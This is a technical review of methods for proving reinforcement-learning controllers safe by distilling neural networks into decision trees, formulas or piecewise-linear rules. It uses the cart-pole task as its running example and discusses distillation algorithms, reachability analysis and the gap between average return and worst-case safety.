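# Verifying small symbolic models so that reinforcement learning can be used in safety-critical control

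## Why learned controllers are hard to approve, and the case for small symbolic models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to control something, such as a robot arm, a power grid or a character in a video game. The program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts itself to increase its total score over time, without being told which action is right in each situation. The resulting controller is now usually a neural network, a function with so many adjustable weights that no person can check it by reading it.

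Such networks can control very well, but it is hard to prove that one will never steer a physical machine into danger. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call the lack of rigorous guarantees a major barrier to deployment. One proposed solution is to copy the network's behaviour into a small symbolic model (a decision tree, a short program, a set of rules or a closed-form formula) and prove that model safe.

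### Balancing a pole on a cart

A standard exercise in the field, which Barto, Sutton and Anderson described in 1983, shows all the basic concepts. A pole stands upright on a cart, attached by a hinge without a motor, and the cart runs along a frictionless track. The controller has to keep the pole from falling by pushing the cart left or right.

Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the reference page for the version that most researchers use, specifies the task. The *state* consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The controller has two possible *actions*, pushing the cart left or right with the same fixed force, and it receives a *reward* of +1 after every step. An *episode* is one run of the task. It starts with each of the four state values drawn at random between −0.05 and 0.05 (for the angle, in radians, that is just under 3 degrees either way). It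 ends in failure if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Otherwise it stops after 500 steps, or after 200 in an older version. OCaml's *package fehu*, a reimplementation with the same constants, sets a step at 0.02 seconds, so 200 steps last four seconds and 500 last ten. The cart has a mass of 1.0, the pole has a mass of 0.1, and each push has a force of 10.

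A *policy* is a rule that maps the observed state to an action. "Push towards the side the pole is leaning to" is a simple but poor policy. A neural network that takes in the four numbers and outputs "left" or "right" is also a policy. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, which in this task is the number of steps the pole stayed up. Training looks for a policy with a high *expected* return, which is the average return over all the episodes that the random starts can produce.

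The policy and cart form a *closed loop* because each push changes the next state, which then determines the next push. If f is the *dynamics model* (the equations for how the cart and pole move under each action) and π is the policy, then the state at step t+1 is f(s_t, π(s_t)). This loop makes safety hard to judge from single decisions. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy's actions lead to the states it must handle later, so small errors can build up, and a policy that looks robust at every step may still lead to an accident many steps later.

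### Why a high score is not a safety argument

Engineers call a system *safety-critical* when its failure would kill people, damage property or do other unacceptable harm. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give passenger aircraft, road vehicles, medical devices and nuclear power plants as examples, and they regard verification, validation, assurance and certification as the largest barriers to autonomous control in such systems. Reinforcement learning optimises average performance. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, point out that the worst case often matters more in safety-critical systems, which makes fragile learned policies hard to adopt.

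Even on the cart-pole, a policy that scores well in tests can be hard to prove safe. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained 53 decision-tree policies by two different methods and picked out six that scored at least 490 of a possible 500 over 30 episodes. For each of the six, they tried to prove that no start in the permitted range leads to a failure within 200 steps, but none of the proofs succeeded. For one policy, the proof reached only step 27, about half a second.

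A missing proof does not show that a policy fails, but for two of the six the researchers also found runs in which the pole fell or the cart left the track before step 200. One of these policies failed from 12 of 100 million randomly sampled starts. If it had lost all 500 points on each of those starts, its average return would have dropped by 0.00006. A test of 1,000 episodes has roughly a 1 in 8,300 chance of including such a failure, and a 95% chance of seeing one would require about 25 million episodes.

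Although designers of learning systems often reward the wrong thing, the cart-pole reward covers the safety requirement completely, because the policy earns a point for every step until it reaches an unsafe state and nothing after that. The problem is that the return is averaged over sampled starts, so a few bad episodes among a great many good ones barely lower the average. Ranking the six policies by return also gave a different order from ranking them by how many steps König and colleagues could prove safe.

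Those six policies were trees. Curcio and colleagues tested networks, using official pre-trained policies from RL Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection. They checked the policies against the safety requirements implicit in their own reward functions and found that the networks generally failed to satisfy any safety guarantee.

More careful testing can support a bound on the probability of failure. Curcio and colleagues propose a method that produces a certificate of the form "with confidence at least 1 − δ, the probability of a violation is at most ε". The simplest way to obtain such a certificate is to run N independent episodes and see no failure. If the true failure probability were above ε, the chance of N clean runs would be below (1 − ε)^N, so N must be large enough to bring that value below δ. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, about 3,000 clean runs are enough. The tree with 12 failures in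 100 million would almost certainly obtain this certificate, and the certificate would be correct, because the tree's failure probability is below one in a thousand. The certificate holds only for the distribution of starts and disturbances that the tester sampled from.

Whether that is good enough depends on how rare failures must be. In commercial aviation, a failure is "extremely improbable" if its probability is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion flight hours. Hobbs and colleagues report that manufacturers must show that safety constraints hold for any failure more likely than this. Demonstrating such a rate with 95% confidence from failure-free operation alone would take about three billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

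### What a proof adds

Formal verification replaces testing a sample of cases with a proof. The engineer states the requirement mathematically and proves that every possible execution of a mathematical model of the system meets it. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) contrasts this with *falsification*, a deliberate search for failures. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but a search that finds none does not guarantee that there are none.

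For the cart-pole the requirement fits on one line. Let S₀ be the set of permitted starts and n the *horizon*, the number of steps that the proof is to cover:

for every s₀ in S₀ and every t ≤ n, the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees of upright.

S₀ is a four-dimensional box with infinitely many points in it, so no list of test runs could ever exhaust it. A common way to deal with this is to compute with whole sets of states instead of single ones. Starting from S₀, the verifier works out the set S₁ of all states that the closed loop can be in after one step, then from S₁ the set S₂, and so on:

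S_{i+1} = { f(s, π(s)) : s in S_i }.

The *reachable set* is all the states that the loop can enter in this way. If no S_i up to step n contains an unsafe state, the requirement holds through step n for every start, including the twelve in a hundred million that a tester would miss. To prove safety beyond step n, one can look for an *invariant*, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If an invariant contains all the starts and no unsafe state, the policy is safe at every step, at least in the model.

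The exact sets quickly become too complicated to store, so verifiers usually replace them with simpler shapes, such as boxes, that are slightly too large. If the enlarged sets stay out of the unsafe region, the exact sets do too, so a verdict of "safe" is a proof. A verdict of "unsafe" may be a false alarm, because the overlap between an enlarged set and the unsafe region may contain only states that the real system never enters. A method is *sound* if its "safe" verdicts are always proofs, and *complete* if it also recognises every safe policy. The verifier of König and colleagues is sound but incomplete, so they looked for actual failing runs before calling any of their six policies unsafe.

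A verifier that cannot prove a policy safe often returns a *counterexample*, a state or a run in which the requirement fails. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) found one for a policy that plays a simplified Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a bouncing ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The policy, a decision tree with 31 nodes, had played perfectly in all its test games. The researchers described the tree and the game as logical and arithmetic constraints and gave these to Z3, a program that determines whether such constraints have a solution. Z3 showed that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it.

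### The argument for small symbolic models

Bastani and colleagues also introduced the argument followed in most later work on the subject. The argument is below, with the evidence its supporters offer for each premise.

1. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning perform well but resist proof. Their success in games and robotics is the reason for wanting to use them at all. As for proof, even checking a single decision of a network over a range of inputs is NP-hard, which means that every known exact method can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

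2. Engineers can prove small symbolic models safe. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, typically about one state variable at a time ("is the angular velocity below 0.1?"), that ends in an action. The questions cut the space of states into boxes, and within each box the action never changes, so a verifier can treat the boxes one by one. For a cart-pole tree with a single question and two possible answers, Bastani and colleagues had a safety proof in 1.5 seconds, though it covered only ten steps and used a linear approximation of the cart's dynamics. They also measured how far one can disturb a state in Atari Pong before the policy changes its action. For a tree of 769 nodes this took under three seconds per state. For a network the same question took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states, and on a fifth the tool had no answer after an hour.

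3. A small symbolic model can imitate the network well enough. The network that comes out of reinforcement learning is the *original policy*. Researchers record which actions it chooses in many states and train a simpler policy, the *surrogate*, to choose the same ones, a procedure known as *distillation*. The share of tested states in which the two agree is the surrogate's *fidelity*. VIPER, the distillation algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, produced the 769-node tree from a network with a perfect score in Atari Pong, and the tree's score was perfect too. They had a reason to expect this. Earlier work on compressing networks had suggested that large networks do better because they are easier to train, and not because simpler models are unable to represent an equally good solution. If so, a network can find the solution and a tree can hold it.

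4. Therefore engineers can use reinforcement learning where regulators or customers demand a proof.

In the third premise, "well enough" could mean that the surrogate matches the network's score, that it chooses the same action in nearly every state, or that it does so in every state. Which of these the argument needs depends on what the surrogate is for.

### Four uses of the small model

The conclusion does not settle whether the symbolic model or the network controls the machine. Researchers have given four answers, and a proof covers something different in each case.

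The simplest way to use a symbolic surrogate is to deploy it in place of the network, as Bastani and colleagues intended. A proof about the surrogate then covers the controller that runs, for the initial states, time horizon and dynamics model assumed in the proof. The network is used only to train the surrogate, so its own behavior in rare states no longer matters.

Others keep the network as the controller and use the verified surrogate as evidence about it. The proof then covers only the surrogate, and applying it to the network requires a separate argument that the two behave alike. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) takes this approach with simulated teams of five to seven drones. The decision trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of test states. A verification program that calculates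 probabilities put the trees' risk of a collision at 0.3%, below the permitted 1%. The researchers then ran the networks in simulation and found that the safety figures differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. Because this comparison relies on a sample of simulated runs, it is evidence that the result applies to the networks, but not proof.

A third possibility is to add a *shield*, a component that checks each of the network's actions at run time and replaces any that could lead to danger. A small verified policy can supply the replacement. A proof about the shield covers the whole system, whatever the network proposes. Hobbs and colleagues, who call this approach "run time assurance", see a practical advantage in that engineers can retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof.

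Finally, a designer can build a network that chooses the same action as the symbolic model in every possible state, not just the tested ones. A proof about the symbolic model's behavior then also applies to the network.

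## How a small symbolic policy is obtained, and what is lost

Most small policies come from distillation, which trains a small model to choose the same actions as a neural network in a set of example states. This is harder than ordinary supervised learning because the small model's actions affect which states come next, so it can steer the system into states unlike any in its training data.

### Plain imitation, and why the copy drifts

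The simplest procedure is to run the network for many episodes, record each state together with the network's action, and fit a tree to the records. Farooq and Iqbal made the trees for their simulated drones this way, from 100,000 recorded pairs with 50 numbers describing each state. Qian, Guo and Zhao still used this procedure in *ReShap* (2026), recording 1,000 episodes in each of three tasks, two of them Atari games. They fitted trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions to the same records, and the trees generally did best.

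The usual algorithm for fitting a tree is CART, which dates from 1984. It starts with all recorded states in one group, tries every variable and every threshold, and keeps the split that produces the two groups with the most uniform actions. A common measure of how mixed the actions are is the Gini index, 1 − Σ p_k², where p_k is the share of the group's states for which the network chose action k. The index is 0 when all the actions agree and 0.5 for an even mix of two. CART then splits each new group in the same way until the groups are uniform or the tree reaches a size limit. It never revises an earlier split, so its trees can be larger than necessary.

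Such a tree can agree with the network in nearly every recorded state and still fail. Suppose the network keeps the cart-pole within a degree of upright. The records then contain almost no states in which the pole leans by five degrees. If the tree makes a small mistake and the pole leans further than it ever did under the network, the tree has to act in a state outside the range it was trained on, so a second mistake is more likely than the first.

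A rough worst case shows how much return this can lose. Suppose the copy disagrees with the network in one state out of 1,000 and never recovers from a disagreement. A mistake at step t of a 500-step episode then loses the remaining 500 − t points, and the expected loss is about 0.001 × (500 + 499 + … + 1), or 125 points. So a copy with 99.9% fidelity could lose a quarter of the return. In general, the loss can grow with T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate.

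One remedy is to widen the training data. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) added random noise to the network's actions while recording its behaviour. The noise pushed the pole close to falling, so the records also showed how the network recovers. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) grouped the recorded states into clusters, scattered new points around the cluster centres and computed the network's action at each point. With either method, researchers have to guess in advance where the copy will stray.

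### Letting the copy drive

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, replaces the guess with an experiment:

1. Run the network, record its states and actions, and fit a first copy.
2. Run the copy and record the states that it enters.
3. Compute the action that the network would have chosen in each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and fit a new copy to the whole collection.
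5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the copy that performs best.

Step 3 is fast because the expert is a network, which can label thousands of states in a second. With a human driver as the expert, it would be slow and expensive. The procedure needs a simulator in which early copies can crash harmlessly.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues adapt the loop by adding only those states in which the copy's action differs markedly from the network's. Another variant, in the 2024 walking-robot paper *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, alternates between the network and the copy within an episode, in a ratio that changes from one episode to the next.

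Basic DAgger counts every disagreement equally. A wrong push does little harm when the pole is almost upright, because the next push can correct it, but it ends the episode when the pole is about to pass 12 degrees. A tree with a limited number of nodes should use them for the states near that limit.

### Weighting mistakes by their cost

Bastani and colleagues constructed a small example in which judging controllers by their number of errors favours the worse one. With concrete numbers, the example is a corridor of 19 squares, numbered −9 to 9 from left to right. The controller starts on square 0 and has at most 30 steps. A trapdoor in square −8 leads to a prize of 30 points, square 9 is worth 29.5 points, and square −9 is worth nothing. The original policy walks left to square −8 and goes down the trapdoor.

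A copy that always goes left agrees with the original policy on nine of the ten squares it visits, but it walks past the trapdoor and collects nothing. Another copy, which always goes right, collects 29.5 points. It agrees on only one of its ten squares, because on the others the original policy would still have time to turn back to the trapdoor. Since 0-1 accuracy only counts agreements, it gives the copy that collects nothing 90% and the other 10%.

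The distillation algorithm VIPER instead measures mistakes by how much return they lose. Let V(s) be the return that the network collects from state s onwards, and let Q(s,a) be the return from taking action a in state s and then following the network. A copy that chooses action a in state s loses V(s) − Q(s,a). The sum of these losses over the states that the copy visits equals the difference in expected return between the network and the copy. In the corridor, the left-going copy loses 30 points at square −8, and the right-going copy loses half a point when it steps onto square 9.

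VIPER uses a simpler upper bound on this loss, which depends only on the state:

weight(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s,a).

The weight of a state s is the most reward that a single wrong action in s can lose. Suppose that in one cart-pole state a left push leads to 490 more points and a right push to 489, while in another a left push leads to 3 and a right push to 480. The weights of the two states are 1 and 477.

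In each round, VIPER runs the latest copy (the network itself in the first round) for a fixed number of episodes. It labels the states with the network's actions and adds them to the collection, as in DAgger. It then draws a new training set from the collection, picking each pair with a probability proportional to its weight, and passes that set to CART. The second cart-pole state would appear 477 times as often as the first. The resampling applies the weights, so CART needs no change. After the last round, VIPER returns the copy that scored best in cross-validation. When a training method produces only a probability for each action and no Q, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of that probability instead.

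The weight is cruder than the loss it approximates, since it reflects the worst possible action rather than the one the copy would take. In the corridor, an impossible move (such as going down where there is no trapdoor) ends the episode with no points. The worst action therefore loses about 30 points on almost every square, and VIPER's weights would barely differ between squares. The example is a good argument against counting errors, but support for VIPER's particular weights has to come from theory and experiment.

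The theory is a bound on the cost J, defined as the negative of the expected return:

J(copy) ≤ J(network) + Tε + lower-order terms.

Here T is again the number of steps, and ε is the average weighted error of the best policy in the permitted class, measured on the states that the successive copies visited. The corresponding bound for DAgger is uTε, where ε counts unweighted errors and u is the most total reward that a single mistake can lose. On the cart-pole, u can be as large as T, so the bound can grow as T², as it does for plain imitation. VIPER's bound includes the severity of mistakes through the weights in its ε. A state where a mistake would be severe therefore adds to the bound only if the copy gets it wrong, whereas u stays large however well the copy handles such states.

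The theorem assumes a convex loss, which decision trees do not have, so Bastani and colleagues describe their use of CART as a heuristic. Even when the bound holds, it applies to expected return and does not prove that the policy is safe.

In the experiments, the weighting made trees much smaller. On Atari Pong, DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to reach the perfect score of 21, and VIPER needed 769. For a score of 20, DAgger needed 3,459 and VIPER 127. DAgger's perfect-scoring tree also took more than ten times as long as VIPER's to check for robustness (36 to 40 seconds per state). These trees take the positions and velocities of the ball and paddle as input, while the network they imitate takes the screen image. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the tree needed 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, a loss of about 4%.

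VIPER's advantage over DAgger may not hold for very small trees. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) found that VIPER and a simpler DAgger-style method performed similarly when the trees were small enough to read.

### Slanted splits for continuous actions

The half-cheetah tree is so large partly because the task has continuous actions. The network outputs a smoothly varying torque for each joint, and a tree with one fixed action per leaf can only approximate that in steps. Each split also tests only one variable, which makes it parallel to an axis, so the tree needs a staircase of splits to follow a slanted boundary.

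Lopez-Miguel and colleagues deal with both problems. Each split in their trees compares a weighted sum of several variables with a threshold (w·x ≤ b), and each leaf holds a linear function of the state. To find a split, the program draws random planes through recorded states and measures how well a linear regression on each side reproduces the network's actions. It refines the best plane with an evolutionary search. Afterwards it deletes coefficients that contribute little and merges neighbouring regions that can share a single linear function.

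On the mountain car task, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the final policy had two rules. With position x and velocity v scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the acceleration is 0.8x + 0.4 in one region and 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 everywhere else. This policy matched the network's performance. Across nine tasks, the method did as well as or better than ordinary trees, usually with far fewer parameters. On the half-cheetah task, the ordinary tree was no larger but performed much worse. The compactness makes verification somewhat harder, because the regions are no longer boxes. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave verification to future work.

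A closer match to the network's actions did not always bring a higher reward. On the inverted double pendulum, where one pole balances on top of another, small deviations in the action had a large effect on stability.

### Copying a network into a formula

The symbolic model can also be a formula that computes the action directly from the state. Symbolic regression searches for both the form of such a formula and its constants. A typical program starts with a population of random expressions, alters and recombines those that fit the data best, and penalises long ones.

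Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, describe a complete procedure for two tasks, balancing a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. They trained a network, sampled states from the record of its training, and searched for formulas with a limited number of operators that reproduced its actions. The search produced a family of formulas of increasing length. They allowed only basic algebra; adding functions such as the hyperbolic tangent made the formulas longer without improving control.

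Fitting the formula to the network's actions was not enough to match the network's return, so Cyranka and colleagues then adjusted the formula's constants to maximise the return directly. The finished formula therefore takes only its structure from the network. This is harmless if the formula replaces the network, but it is a drawback if the formula is used as evidence about the network, because they made the final adjustment without trying to keep the formula similar to the network.

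Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) argue in *Symbolic Policy Distillation for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work focused on preserving reward and neglected fidelity. Their method, SPID, collects data with a variant of DAgger that uses a geometric mean loss, then runs symbolic regression on it. In tests with six tasks and five reinforcement learning algorithms, SPID preserved both reward and fidelity better than the alternatives.

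Formulas are harder to use when a system has many actuators. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers the control of mobile phone networks, explains that the number of candidate formulas explodes if the search covers all action dimensions jointly. Its method fits one formula per dimension and uses a shield to enforce any constraints that link the dimensions. The formulas are also not always short. The search in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion* (2024) allowed sines, hyperbolic tangents, squares and cubes, up to a total complexity of 90.

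Part of the difficulty may lie in the network. Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, found that ordinary networks learn accurate but very irregular functions, which short formulas cannot match. They trained networks with a penalty on steep slopes, then distilled them into formulas. With the better of two penalties, the formulas' R² (the share of variation explained) rose by 0.05 on average over 20 datasets. The penalty also made the networks less accurate. On a housing dataset, a moderate penalty lowered the network's own R² from 0.77 to 0.56. All 20 datasets were ordinary prediction problems, and the study did not test any formula in a closed loop. If the same holds for control, engineers who intend to distil a network should train it with such a penalty from the start.

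### Training a tree with no network to copy

Every method so far optimises one policy and delivers another. The alternative is to train the small policy directly. *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* does this for formulas, using a neural network to generate candidate expressions. Trees were long difficult to train directly. When Bastani and colleagues tried an older method on the cart-pole, it reached only 104 of 200 points after 200,000 episodes.

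Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy by gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter in the direction that raises the return. This does not work for the thresholds in a decision tree. After a slight change to a threshold, almost every state still follows the same branch, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

SYMPOL, the method of Marton and colleagues, gets round this by writing the tree as arithmetic. Each leaf l has an action a_l and an indicator that equals 1 if the state ends up in that leaf and 0 otherwise, and the policy is the sum of a_l times the indicator over all leaves. The indicator is a product of split results, and each split computes

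round(σ(s_i − τ)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where s_i is the variable in question and τ is the threshold. The result is 1 if s_i exceeds τ and 0 if it does not, exactly as in an ordinary tree. To calculate gradients, the program pretends that the rounding is absent and uses the slope of the smooth function σ, a trick known as the straight-through operator. It treats the choice of variable at each split in a similar way. The policy that acts is thus a genuine tree at every moment of training, and only the direction of improvement is approximate.

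A second model, the critic, estimates the value of states during training. It can be a full-size neural network because it isn't used for control afterwards. Training a decision tree policy is less stable than training a neural network policy, since changing the tree's top split can change the path every state takes through it. Marton and colleagues counter this by gradually collecting more experience between updates, up to 128 times the initial amount, and increasing the batch size at the same rate.

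They compared SYMPOL with trees distilled from a network, limited to five or eight levels of questions. Higher returns are better in every row:

| Task | Network | SYMPOL | Distilled, depth 5 | Distilled, depth 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 446 | 476 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −97 | −75 |
| Mountain car (continuous) | 95 | 94 | 97 | 96 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −1,251 | −854 |
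| Lunar lander | 241 | −57 | −197 | −150 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5 nodes after redundant branches were removed, while the two sets of distilled trees averaged 60.3 and 291.6. On the pendulum, direct training recovered most of the performance lost in distillation, with a much smaller tree. On the lunar lander, where a spacecraft has to touch down gently, it did better than the distilled trees but far worse than the network. Each figure is the average of only 25 episodes, five from each of five training runs, so the small differences mean little.

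Marton and colleagues also show a benefit of a readable tree. In a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava, the tree solved the task, but its splits showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid the lava. It got stuck when the researchers moved the goal. Retraining with random positions fixed this.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) argues that SYMPOL extends to any gradient-based reinforcement learning algorithm because it leaves the algorithm unchanged. An engineer who plans to deploy the tree can train it directly and does not need to check how closely it matches a neural network policy. Direct training does not help someone who wants to keep an existing network in control and learn something about it.

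### A network that equals a table of linear rules

Another option is to keep a network but restrict its design so that it can only compute a simple function. *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) presents a network that computes one linear rule for each region of the state space.

The key part is an *abstraction layer* directly behind the input. The designer divides the range of each state variable into intervals of equal width, which cuts the state space into boxes. If variable x_i starts at L_i and its intervals have width d_i, the layer replaces x_i with the two ends of its interval:

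lower end = L_i + ⌊(x_i − L_i)/d_i⌋ · d_i, upper end = lower end + d_i,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The later layers receive only these ends, so their input is identical for all states in the same box, and so is their output. That output is not the action but a list of coefficients b, c₁, …, c_n. The action is b + c₁x₁ + … + c_n x_n, calculated from the exact state.

In their running example there are two state variables, each between −2 and 2, which change according to ẋ₁ = x₂ − x₁³ and ẋ₂ = a, where a is the action. Intervals of width 2 give four boxes. After training, the researchers fed one state from each box into the network and read off the rules, here rounded:

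| Region | Action |
|---|---|
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | −0.166 − 1.744x₁ − 1.823x₂ |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | −0.204 − 1.801x₁ − 1.868x₂ |
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ < 0 | −0.275 − 1.888x₁ − 1.934x₂ |
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | −0.295 − 1.902x₁ − 1.944x₂ |

For the state (0.8, 0.8), the abstraction layer outputs the interval from 0 to 2 for each variable, the later layers output the coefficients in the last row of the table, and the action is about −3.37. With unrounded coefficients, the table gives the same action as the network in every state. Tian and colleagues prove that the closed-loop system follows the same path whether the table or the network controls it, so a safety proof for the table also holds for the network, without any need to measure how closely the two match.

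Standard algorithms can train the policy because the abstraction layer stays fixed and the rest of the network learns as usual. In four of the tasks, training took 6% to 30% longer than with an ordinary network and reached comparable rewards. The linear rules help keep the table small. On the cart-pole, 16 boxes were enough with linear rules, while using a constant action in each box required 254.

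The largest reported speedup in verification is 438 times, on a task with three state variables and a network of four hidden layers with 200 neurons each. Computing the reachable set took 3.3 seconds with the linear rules. For an ordinary network of the same size, the verification tool Verisig 2.0 took 1,443 seconds on one processor core, and a newer tool, Polar, took 157 seconds. The linear-rule method handled all 26 test cases, while Polar handled 20 and Verisig 2.0 handled nine. The comparison is between different policies trained for the same task, so the speedup comes from choosing this design before training and doesn't apply to verifying a network that has already been trained.

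The most complex test was a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables. The method computed 15 control steps in about 18 minutes, while the other tools ran out of time after two. But the researchers needed only one box to reach their target reward, so the drone's policy was a single linear formula for each of its three control inputs. A task that needed finer boxes would be much harder, because splitting each of 12 variables into two intervals gives 4,096 boxes, and splitting each into three gives 531,441.

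### How size and lost reward grow with the task

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that there is no clear measure of a policy's interpretability. Researchers usually count nodes, leaves or parameters instead. These counts relate more directly to verification, since each leaf adds a region for the verifier to handle.

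Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied ten public networks into trees of at most 1,024 leaves, using plain imitation. Eight of the results show how the loss depends on the task:

| Task | Network's return | Tree's return |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Mountain car | −101 | −102 |
| Acrobot | −84 | −86 |
| Pendulum | −174 | −207 |
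| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar lander | 149 | 233 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On the simple tasks, the tree loses almost none of the network's return. On the two running robots it loses 44% and 54%, probably because 1,024 leaves are too few, according to Ringer and Tokic. The tree is also less reliable on the walker, where its returns have a spread of 1,061 points, compared with 401 for the network. On the lunar lander, the tree does better than the network, which was weak. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better.

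VIPER's half-cheetah tree lost only 4%, but two differences probably made it look better. It was almost five times as large as a tree with 1,024 leaves (2,047 nodes), and the network it imitated scored less than half as much as the one in the table. A tree large enough to copy a mediocre controller may be too small to copy an excellent one for the same machine.

Teams of agents also need large trees. In Farooq and Iqbal's work on drones, trees limited to 15 levels had about 1,800 internal nodes per drone, and those limited to 20 levels had about 4,200.

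Many leaves are unnecessary. Ringer and Tokic tried three pruning methods. The most successful counts how often the policy passes through each node, removes the least visited nodes in batches, and runs the pruned tree again. If the return has fallen by more than a set tolerance, the program splits the batch in half and tries each half separately. On the cart-pole, the tree shrank to six leaves without losing performance. In most tasks, the return changed little at first as leaves were removed, then dropped sharply. On the continuous version of the lunar lander, the average return was 237 with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116 and 206 with 32. The spread around each average was 90 to 165 points, so the rise from 138 to 206 may be partly chance.

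Pruning a tree's least-visited nodes is risky in a safety-critical system. Those nodes handle the rarest states, and rare failures barely change the average return used to judge whether a node matters. An engineer should prune before proving the tree safe, and repeat the proof after any later cut.

### Losses that the reward does not show

A copy can get a perfect test score and still be a worse controller than the original network. Al-Tamari and Kadour distilled a network that balances a pole by applying a smoothly varying force into a decision tree with seven levels. They gave the tree an extra variable, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity, so that a single split could use both. The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, as the network did.

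The network held the pole almost still with small corrections. The tree can only choose among a fixed set of forces, so it rapidly reversed the force, pushing the pole back and forth between two angles. Engineers call this *chattering*. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that it could cause severe wear in a real machine, but the reward, one point for each step the pole stays up, does not penalise it. They suggest smoothing the tree's output with a filter, which a safety proof would have to include because it would be part of the closed loop. Linear functions in the leaves would also help, because the force could then vary within a region.

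Simple formulas can hide more serious faults. Cyranka and colleagues searched for starting states from which a controller with a high average return performs badly for a long time. They found many more for short formulas than for the original networks, with very small networks in between. The formulas had about the same average return as the networks, so an engineer who chose between them on that basis would not have noticed the difference. In some runs the pendulum repeated the same motion forever and never settled upright. The researchers proved mathematically that these runs exist, to rule out rounding errors in the simulation. They studied only two tasks, and part of their search used simulators with a different time step or integration method from the one used in training.

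## How a small policy is proved safe, and repaired when the proof fails

A decision tree divides the state space into boxes and assigns one action to each, and a verifier can use these boxes to track the system from all permitted starting states at once.

### Pushing boxes through a tree

Suppose a system has a single state variable, a position x that starts in [−0.4, 0.4]. Each step adds the action a to the position. A decision tree with one test chooses a = −0.3 if x is above 0 and a = +0.3 otherwise. To be safe, x must never leave [−0.4, 0.4].

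The verifier cuts the starting interval at the tree's threshold and moves each piece by its own action:

- States from −0.4 to 0 move up by 0.3 and land between −0.1 and 0.3.
- States above 0 and up to 0.4 move down by 0.3 and land between −0.3 and 0.1.

So after one step every state is in [−0.3, 0.3]. This lies inside the starting interval, so the same calculation applies to every later step. The starting interval is therefore an invariant, and this one calculation is enough to prove the policy safe for an unlimited time.

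The result depends on cutting the set of states at the policy's thresholds. Without the cut, the verifier could only bound a between −0.3 and 0.3, so it would get [−0.7, 0.7] after one step and raise a false alarm. A neural network has no such thresholds, so the verifier has to bound the network's output over each set of states. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason verification scales much better for controllers with one fixed action per box.

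With more variables the procedure is the same. If the tree has leaves R₁, …, R_L with actions a₁, …, a_L, one step turns a collection of boxes S_i into

S_{i+1} = all sets f̂(b ∩ R_j, a_j), for every box b in S_i and every leaf j,

where f̂ is a version of the dynamics model that returns a box at least as large as the true result. Cutting a box along a leaf is exact, because both have sides parallel to the axes. The dynamics cause the excess.

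Suppose a position x and a velocity v both start between 0 and 1, and x grows by v at each step. After one step, the smallest box containing every possible state is [0, 2] × [0, 1], but the exact set of states is a parallelogram with half the box's area. The box includes position 2 with velocity 0, which is impossible because x can reach 2 only if v is 1. If that corner belongs to the unsafe region, the verifier raises a false alarm.

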